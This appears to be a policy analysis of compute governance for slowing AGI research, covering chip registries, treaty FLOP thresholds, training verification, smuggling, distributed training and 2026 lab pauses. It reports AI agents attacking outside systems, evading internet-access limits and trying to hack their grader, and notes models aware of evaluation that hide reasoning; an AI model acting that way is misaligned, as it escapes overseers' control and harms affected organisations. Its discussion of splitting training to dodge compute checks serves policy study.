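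Analysts compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimated the world's stock in January 2026 at 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

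Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Their growing share makes control easier in one respect, because five companies would be accountable for most of the chips. But computing power outside those companies also increased, because the total grew much faster than the share held by others shrank.

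*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch estimates that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 per cent. It also cites a view from RAND that the American lead in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. Estimates for China are especially uncertain, partly because Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries.

In November 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power available to its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts, more than San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. A site Microsoft is building in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. About 80 per cent of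 such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

New Carlisle has the most power, but Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity because chips differ in efficiency. Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, the largest Chinese site that Epoch AI has described in detail, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*, 2026). That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*), so Colossus 2 must have nearly 1.2 million.

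Outsiders can already find many of these sites. Epoch AI starts from news and company announcements, then examines commercial satellite images and building permits. Its researchers can estimate a site's electrical power from the cooling equipment visible outside. By September 2026 they had covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. A government with spy satellites and the authority to demand sales records should be able to do considerably better.

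Inspecting the 86 sites that Epoch has verified would still miss the remaining 56 per cent of the world's compute. Some of it is in large data centres that Epoch has not verified, particularly in China, which has only three of the 86 sites, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. The rest is in smaller facilities that are harder to find. Ownership of chips is much more concentrated than their location, so a rule aimed at the five largest owners would cover more compute than inspections at the 86 sites.

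### How many chips a training run needs

Anyone who knows how many chips a site has can estimate how long a given training run would take there:

Training time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that they achieve in practice. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and 40 per cent is a reasonable utilisation for a large run.

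On these assumptions, 100,000 chips do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and complete 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A site with 1,000 chips would need about eight years for the same run, by which time the model would be long out of date, but the site could complete 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Sixteen chips, which would fit in two servers, do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

Rearranging the formula gives the size of site that a regulator has to watch. If a cheat is willing to wait a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 7,900 chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill, needs about 790, and 10^24 needs about 80. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 chips, 80 chips would cost $2.5 million, which many companies and some individuals could afford.

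Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Controlling every site with more than several thousand chips is therefore close to enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but clearly not enough for a limit of 10^24.

The number of places to check rises just as quickly. The 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 would fill 1,500 clusters of 10,000 or 150,000 clusters of 100. The real distribution is far more concentrated than that, but a government that wanted to be sure nobody was training at 10^24 FLOP would still have to look for the clusters of 100.

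### The compute rules in MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published the most detailed set of compute rules, as a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They want to prevent superintelligence and halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Their draft also restricts some research into better methods.

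The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers could do runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only if they first handed over their code, their training data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and officials could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

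A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would stop frontier development. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the largest runs of 2025 probably used more than 100 times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict the scale at which models become dangerous, and to leave room for improvements in algorithms.

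People could still use existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and a treaty could not recall the many that anyone can download. The draft treaty limits further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP. Officials could also exempt projects they considered safe, such as medical systems and self-driving cars, even above the main limit.

To enforce the training limits, the draft requires governments to register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, or with more memory than 16 H100s have, and to bring it into a monitored site. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. A company could keep its large data centre in place and still own the chips. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to someone else's building and use it remotely, much as cloud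 customers already do.

Governments would have 120 days to finish. After that, they would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until an inspector certified their destruction, so that nobody could report a chip as scrap and then repair it.

The deadline looks optimistic. Under the schedule in an appendix to the same report, officials would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those of 1,000 by the tenth, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. This order is sensible because the largest sites could break the training limit within hours or days, but it would leave known gaps in the system for much longer than 120 days.

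The 16-chip line suits the 10^24 FLOP training limit better than the 10^23 limit on further training of old models. On the assumptions used above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and faster, lower-precision arithmetic. Either wait would discourage most people. But even on the slower estimate, 16 chips could pass the 10^23 limit in about six months, and the cluster would be too small to require registration.

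Controlling new chips would be easier than finding ones that companies have already sold, considerably so according to *The Closing Window*. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a registered site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. The coalition could also limit total production, so that no country built up enough spare capacity to race ahead after leaving the treaty. Exports to countries outside the treaty would normally be forbidden.

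### Miotti's compute cap

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had proposed the same ban two years earlier at 10^24 FLOP, which he called the Moratorium Threshold. Above a lower Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they followed safety rules, which might include outside audits. Countries would meet at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, and Miotti expected them to lower it as algorithms improved.

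His version would restrict much more of ordinary life. It prohibits possessing and using systems above the upper limit as well as developing them, which would make many widely used models illegal today. The lower limit is also very strict, because a single H100 can do 10^21 operations in about a month. Monitoring at that level would have to include individual researchers and hobbyists.

He said much less about how to check compliance. Countries would report their own large concentrations of hardware and later negotiate a procedure for outside investigators. His definition of FLOP could also cause trouble because it counts only 32-bit operations. Most large training runs use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a developer could argue that few of the operations in its run count. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting operations in whatever format gives the higher total.

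The table applies the formula to these proposals and to the laws and bills in the previous section. The last column shows how easily governments could find a cluster big enough to finish the run in a year, based on estimates by Scher and colleagues.

| Training compute | Where the figure appears | Chips needed to finish in 30 days | Chips needed to finish in a year | Finding the one-year cluster |
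|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York laws, Hawley's bill | 96,000 | 7,900 | Probably fairly easy |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Sanders and Casar's bill | 9,600 | 790 | Uncertain |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in both draft treaties | 960 | 80 | Quite difficult |
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring in MIRI's draft | 10 | 1 | Not practical |
| 10^21 FLOP | Safety rules in Miotti's draft | 1 | Less than 1 | Not practical |

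Each tenfold reduction in a limit makes the cluster needed to reach it ten times smaller. The two draft treaties set a safer limit than existing laws do, but this removes most of the advantage of having only a few large sites to watch.

### Telling training from inference

A treaty that let companies keep running old models would need a way not only to find the chips but also to tell whether a data centre was answering customers' questions or secretly training a new model on the same machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed the possible methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

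One approach resembles a financial audit. The operator keeps a log of everything its chips do, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work to check whether they get the same results. If the log accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few are left for a prohibited run. Companies and governments would not want rivals to see their models or data, so the inspectors would have to repeat the work in a data centre that both sides trusted to keep secrets, which would be hard to build.

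Inspectors could also restrict how much data moves between groups of chips. During ordinary training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full set of updates is about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a text answer to a customer is usually a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside, which would be enough for answering questions but not for efficient training across many groups. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing anybody's code.

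Reinforcement learning makes it harder for inspectors to infer training from network traffic alone. Much of the computing in that stage is inference, in which the model produces attempts at a task, and these attempts are small enough to send over a slow connection. A developer could spread the inference over many isolated groups of chips and update the model on one of them. The problem would grow as developers shift more effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

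A more ambitious method is to attach a secure processor to every AI chip. The processor could record samples of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicated with, and its casing could destroy the chip if somebody tried to open the casing. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers might design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They doubted inspectors could learn much from a chip's power consumption, because a state trying to cheat could disguise it.

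Few of these methods were ready in 2024, and most needed years of research. A year later, Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress on secure chips and estimated that good versions were two to five years away. In 2026, *The Closing Window* still described a need to move from prototypes and demonstrations to equipment that could withstand attack by a state.

Governments that wanted a treaty before monitoring technology matures would have to rely on human inspectors, who could live near the largest data centres, watch the cables and cameras, and demand access to the code. If that failed to convince a rival, the owner could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This would work with today's technology, but switching off the chips would also shut down services that hundreds of millions of people use.

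### Chips that inspectors never see

Smuggling has already shown that chips can escape official records. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. Such a wide range suggests that American officials could not say how many chips were missing to within a factor of ten.

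Even the low estimate is more than 12 times the number of chips needed to do 10^26 FLOP in a year. An inspection system could account for 99 per cent of the world's chips and still miss enough for a frontier-scale run, because 100,000 chips is well under 1 per cent of the total. The absolute number of hidden chips is what matters, and it tends to grow with total production even when the percentage hidden stays the same.

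Smuggled chips are less alarming if China takes part in the agreement. They are hidden from American officials, but many are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres that the Chinese government could find and register. They are also scattered among many buyers, so anyone who wanted to use 100,000 of them for one run would first have to collect them, house them and find about 70 megawatts of power for the chips alone. The danger is that the Chinese government itself might want to hide them, since an American inspector would have no sales records to compare with its declaration.

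A state that expected a treaty might also stockpile chips beforehand. Hidden chips wear out and become less useful as newer ones overtake them, so a stockpile would suit a rush to build AGI in the first few years better than a secret programme lasting decades. This somewhat reduces the risk to a long ban, but not to a pause of two or three years, because the chips would stay useful throughout it.

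Military and intelligence sites are harder to inspect because their owners have legitimate reasons to keep foreigners out. Scher and colleagues propose less intrusive checks for these sites, with more automatic equipment and fewer visits. *The Closing Window* suggests using satellite images, studies of the power supply and records of chip purchases. These methods could reveal a secret site with 100,000 chips, but they would help little if a known military base with a declared need for electricity used a few thousand chips for an undeclared purpose. Secrecy need not rule out an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their distrust.

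States that refuse to join could keep the chips they already had, but would struggle to replace them if every major supplier stopped selling. China is the exception because it has its own supply chain, though Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's, largely because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's supply of usable memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many AI chips.

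Those comparisons matter less for a ban than for a race, because a country does not need to match Nvidia to train a dangerous model. At the efficiency assumed above, the Horinger site could do 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Its Huawei chips might well be less efficient in practice, but even at half the speed the run would take less than three months. Western control of chip supplies could keep China's largest projects smaller than America's, but stopping them would require China's consent.

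Legal exports may also matter more than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Three million is three times the highest estimate of the number of H100s smuggled. A government that wants to keep the option to restrict AGI research would therefore need to consider which exports it licenses before it considers how to stop smuggling.

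### Training over many small sites

All of these arguments depend on a large training run happening in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections. Distributed training splits the run among sites that may be thousands of kilometres apart. In the usual low-communication method, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The sites then exchange their changes, average them and repeat the process. Because they communicate only occasionally and can compress what they send, an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

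Startups have used such methods to pretrain models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, according to research cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The best-known example, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 of 2024, used up to 14 groups of eight chips on three continents and was trained on about a trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Distance slowed the training surprisingly little. Its developers reported that the chips spent between 83 and 96 per cent of the time computing, with the lower figure for training across continents.

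A larger run in 2026, Covenant-72B, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines that participants contributed over the internet. The same formula gives about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. That is still about 200 times less than 10^26 FLOP, and even further below the largest runs of the leading companies.

Covenant-72B used about half of the 10^24 FLOP that the draft treaties would allow, so the next public run of this kind could easily exceed the limit. Someone evading the limit with clusters of 16 H100s, each too small to require registration, would need only five clusters to do 10^24 FLOP in a year, or six if the distance between them reduced efficiency by a fifth. Doing 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 500 clusters, with roughly $250 million worth of chips. It seems feasible for a small company to hide five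 clusters, but hiding 500 would require a large organisation, with many people who might reveal it.

The draft treaty makes such arrangements illegal by counting any chips linked to work together as one cluster, but detecting the link is difficult. The treaty's memory limit helps a little, because each site has to hold the whole model. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes in total, could hold a model of about 80 billion parameters. Developers can fit larger models by storing numbers less precisely or moving some of them to ordinary memory.

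*The Closing Window* suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious transfers between sites, but says competent cheats would probably find ways to avoid detection. Cheats could also rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each part of the run below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid money-laundering checks. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities and share records, as banks do, but a government running its own secret project would not need to rent chips.

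Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks these difficulties make compute governance unworkable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes his view that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so that governing it would mean controlling all the world's computers. He is too pessimistic about the present frontier, where a hidden project would need thousands of expensive and unusual chips. His objection is much stronger against a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and will grow stronger against higher limits if distributed training keeps improving. The leading AI companies still publish research on distributed training because they want to connect their own data centres.

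### Local data-centre moratoria

Local opposition to data centres already restricts compute, although most opponents are not trying to stop AGI. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. A moratorium on new data centres, such as the 2026 pause in Texas, can delay a large project without a treaty or an agreement about what AGI is.

A pause on construction in Texas has gaps as a control on AGI research. It does not affect chips that are already running, including those at Abilene. The five largest planned sites on Epoch's list are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee, so their owners could keep building. A company that lost a site in one state could also build abroad, where inspectors might have less access.

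Even a pause on building data centres across the whole United States would not stop computing capacity from growing. Epoch AI found that the record for electrical power at a single site has recently doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. Power has multiplied by about 2.3 a year and capacity by about 3.3, which suggests that computing per unit of power has improved by roughly 40 per cent a year. Companies could obtain some of that gain by putting new chips into existing buildings. Their capacity would still grow much more slowly than before, so widespread moratoria could help people who only want to slow AI development.

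Moratoria could also make later controls harder. If officials block the largest projects but allow small ones, companies have a reason to spread their chips across more sites and to improve distributed training. Anyone who wants to be able to restrict AGI research later might therefore prefer a few very large, visible data centres to hundreds of small ones.

Planning officials could address part of this problem when they approve a project. They already collect the documents from which outsiders learn about a site's size and power supply. A permit could also require the owner to report how many AI chips the building holds, update the figure when more arrive, and admit inspectors. These conditions would not slow AGI research today, but they would give a national government much of the register it would need if it later decided to stop that research.

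## Whether limits on the leading laboratories are enough

With a register of chips, a government would know where AGI research could take place. A few companies control many of those chips, so limits on those companies might slow progress without the government having to find every cluster. They could also take effect much sooner than a treaty, since an executive can postpone a training run without anyone else's consent.

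### Why a few decisions could slow the frontier

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto wrote that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominated progress at the frontier in September 2026, and expected others to find it hard to catch up. If both companies slowed down, the most capable models would probably arrive later.

These companies also use unreleased models, which are more capable than the ones they sell, to develop the next generation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated how much this speeds up work at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3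 to 3 times. If METR is right, rules about how a few companies use their own models could undo much of the recent acceleration.

A halt by only one company would do much less, because the others could continue. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories, in an open letter, to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes the lack of a pause to each company's doubt that the others would follow.

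### What the laboratories stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their work in 2026, mostly after their models attacked outside systems. The table lists the main interruptions and relies on the companies' own accounts of the training pauses.

| Company and date | Trigger or stated reason | What stopped | What continued | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, for two weeks; its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra, which began on 3 September | METR investigated the attack, but OpenAI controlled the pause |
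| Anthropic, August | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Outside hacking tests, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Model releases, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, late September | An agent in training had evaded limits on its internet access | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, until it had better safeguards | Work on less capable models | OpenAI |
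| OpenAI, 28 September | Its researchers had found unauthorised behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned release of that model | Development of later models | Anyone could see that the model was not on sale |
| Anthropic, November | Better security and alignment; no incident | The start of pretraining for its next model, for at least six weeks | Sales of existing models, and safety work | Anthropic, and any evaluators it allowed to see the schedule |

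Of these delays with a stated length, Anthropic's is the longest. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's announcement that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment (how well it behaves as people intend). Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

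Outsiders have little evidence of how much work these interruptions prevented. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end, but by 22 November the company was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra and a newer internal model. Either the pause had ended by then or OpenAI had done much of the work on those models before it began.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see pretraining start, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. However, the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares, where a false statement could have serious legal consequences. Anthropic therefore probably did postpone something, though the prospectus cannot show that the work would otherwise have started in November.

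Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. The company decides which projects are exempt, so a disputed project could continue throughout the two weeks.

### Amodei's essays and the White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had argued on 12 September for a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown how dangerous a more capable group of misaligned agents could be. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet. He thought even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

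The plan in Amodei's essay has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting", and Anthropic committed only to the first step, so the essay did not stop any training.

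Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the call, according to Alberto, and Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse it. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. That incentive is much weaker for a model that a company uses only internally. KTVU lists break-ins by Google's and Meta's models during tests, so limits on OpenAI and Anthropic alone would miss developers with some of the same problems.

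On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It does not require anyone to stop training a model. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures but cannot make it adopt stricter ones.

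In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also asked for legislation on risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement and the general pace of development. Mathur explains that, under this outline, regulators could block a company from training a model or using it internally. That would be a much stronger check than the accord, but officials would still need something to measure before they could set a limit.

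### A limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed pretraining loss as one of the measurements on which laboratories could base common limits. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its developers refine it. For a test text of *N* tokens,

Loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*(*i*)

where *p*(*i*) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and have a loss of 0. OpenAI uses the name log-perplexity for this measure. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.99 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1.

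OpenAI measures its models' loss, or prediction error, on a part of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and he expects more surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to stop at an agreed loss until they meet a specific condition, such as being able to monitor models whose written reasoning no longer shows what they are doing.

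Unlike a fixed compute ceiling, a loss limit would not weaken as training methods improved. Developers can also measure loss before the later stages of training, and Kaplan (2026) agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps them forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

If recent progress continues, there is little time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data for METR and found that its loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.70 to 0.68 would take about five or six months at the faster rate and 2.7 to 3.6 years at the older one.

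The faster rate is based on only a few models over less than a year. According to thezvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the measurements exaggerate the change. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. Pachocki accepts that the acceleration is real. He attributes it mostly to earlier investments in research and compute, and only partly to AI doing the research.

### Why reinforcement learning escapes the limit

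Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. He welcomed Pachocki's data but objected that developers can make a model far more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

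| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same problem. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

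Pachocki anticipated this objection. He admits that loss does not reflect the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. He thinks such methods bring out abilities that pretraining has already created. If he is right, a loss limit would eventually restrict what reinforcement learning could achieve, but the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that models could improve a great deal before then. thezvi notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years in which OpenAI's models became much more useful.

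Other evidence connects faster progress with the later stages of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the time developers released reasoning models in 2024. The improvement may be smaller in tasks where a computer cannot easily check the answer, because they are less suitable for reinforcement learning. A loss limit would therefore be least effective in programming and mathematics, the subjects most useful for AI research.

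Kaplan also fears that developers would manipulate the measure. A company could stop pretraining just above the limit and spend the rest of its compute on reinforcement learning. If the tasks had faulty scoring, models could learn to pursue a high score instead of doing the work properly. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to take this seriously, since OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program grading them.

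Comparing companies is another difficulty, though probably a smaller one. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains. Even on the same text, models that divide it into longer tokens tend to have a higher loss per token. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring bits per byte, which removes the effect of token length:

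Bits per byte = loss ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

A loss of 0.8 with four-byte tokens and a loss of 0.6 with three-byte tokens both equal about 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft has tested one of its models on OpenAI's private data and found a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A shared limit would require more such tests, on text that none of the companies had used for training. An independent body could keep the text secret and run the tests.

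### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic also said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) attributes the statement to a post on X by Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, while IT之家 attributes it to Kaplan. According to 凤凰网, these models included some that advanced the frontier, and many used far less compute than 10^26 FLOP. No independent count confirms the claim, but it is plausible given Epoch AI's estimate, reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

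This is a serious problem for laws with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, such as California's and New York's. A model could be among the most capable in the world without legally being a frontier model. Anthropic might still have duties because of a larger model, but the duties that apply to each new frontier model might not apply to many of its releases. California's law adds the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. McCandlish gave his figure for a single training run, so some models might cross the threshold once the later training is included. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover more of these models, but perhaps not the smallest ones.

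*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warns that most laws on frontier AI assume that larger pretraining runs are the path to greater capability. Legislators could lower the training-compute threshold, but the laws would then cover many more ordinary models. They could also define large developers by their revenue or total spending on AI research, and apply the rules to every advanced model those developers make. That would cover Anthropic and OpenAI but not a small company that had obtained their methods.

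The disclosure also weakens controls on large computing sites. On the assumptions used earlier for Nvidia's chips, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 2,400 H100s running for a year, compared with 7,900 for a run of 10^26. A leading laboratory also needs compute for experiments, many of which fail, and a hidden project would have to repeat them unless it could copy the results.

### Kaplan's alternatives

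Kaplan would combine several measures instead of relying on loss. According to IT之家, he suggests testing capabilities after training, testing whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, placing auditors inside companies, and having companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor.

Capability tests would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, as a useful limit should. But they can be run only after a developer has built and refined the model, and their results depend on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. Pachocki notes that tests soon become too easy and need replacing, so a limit of 150 points on one index might have to change every year or two. Loss would give an earlier warning, and a regulator could use it to decide which models to test first.

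Testing whether a model can evade monitoring addresses the danger more directly, but a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's automated score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the larger models are also more aware of being evaluated. He acknowledges that more capable models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 has more control than earlier models over the reasoning it does write down.

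Measuring AI's contribution to research would be useful because Kaplan most wants to prevent recursive self-improvement. The measurements are still too rough for a strict limit. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled, but with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, so a company with a limit of two could dispute almost any finding against it. The report also shows a weakness of embedded evaluators, who can warn the company but not the public when they cannot publish their evidence. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

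How much a waiting period slows research depends on its length. Suppose a company needs 120 days of research to produce each new model and cannot start that research until it is allowed to use the previous one. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would lengthen it by 50 to 75 per cent. The actual delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait and prepare experiments to run when it ended.

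### How long followers would take to catch up

Even effective limits on the leaders would leave everyone else free to continue. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the Chinese lag had averaged seven months since 2023. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. These gaps may have changed since, and they vary by type of task.

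A six-week delay uses up 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. If all the leaders stopped and the followers kept their previous pace, the followers would catch up within about a year. After that, a limit on the leaders would no longer hold back the world's most capable models. If Anthropic alone halted, the delay might last only the few months that separate it from its American rivals.

Followers would probably slow down somewhat if the leading laboratories stopped, because they learn a great deal from the leaders. Competitors can see from a successful product which approach works, so they can skip many that don't. Former employees take knowledge to new jobs, and published papers describe some of the methods. Followers can also train their models on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about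 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Distillation mostly helps a follower approach an existing model, so it would become less useful once the leaders stopped releasing better ones. Nobody knows how far the followers' progress depends on distillation. Some have strong research teams and would continue to find improvements. A halt might also help the followers, because researchers at the leading laboratories who wanted to keep working on more capable models could join them.

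Comparisons between released models may understate the leaders' advantage. Charts that Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 凤凰网. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Competitors cannot copy a model that stays private, but Anthropic can still use it for research. A rule that restricted only public releases could therefore increase the leaders' advantage without slowing the most advanced work.

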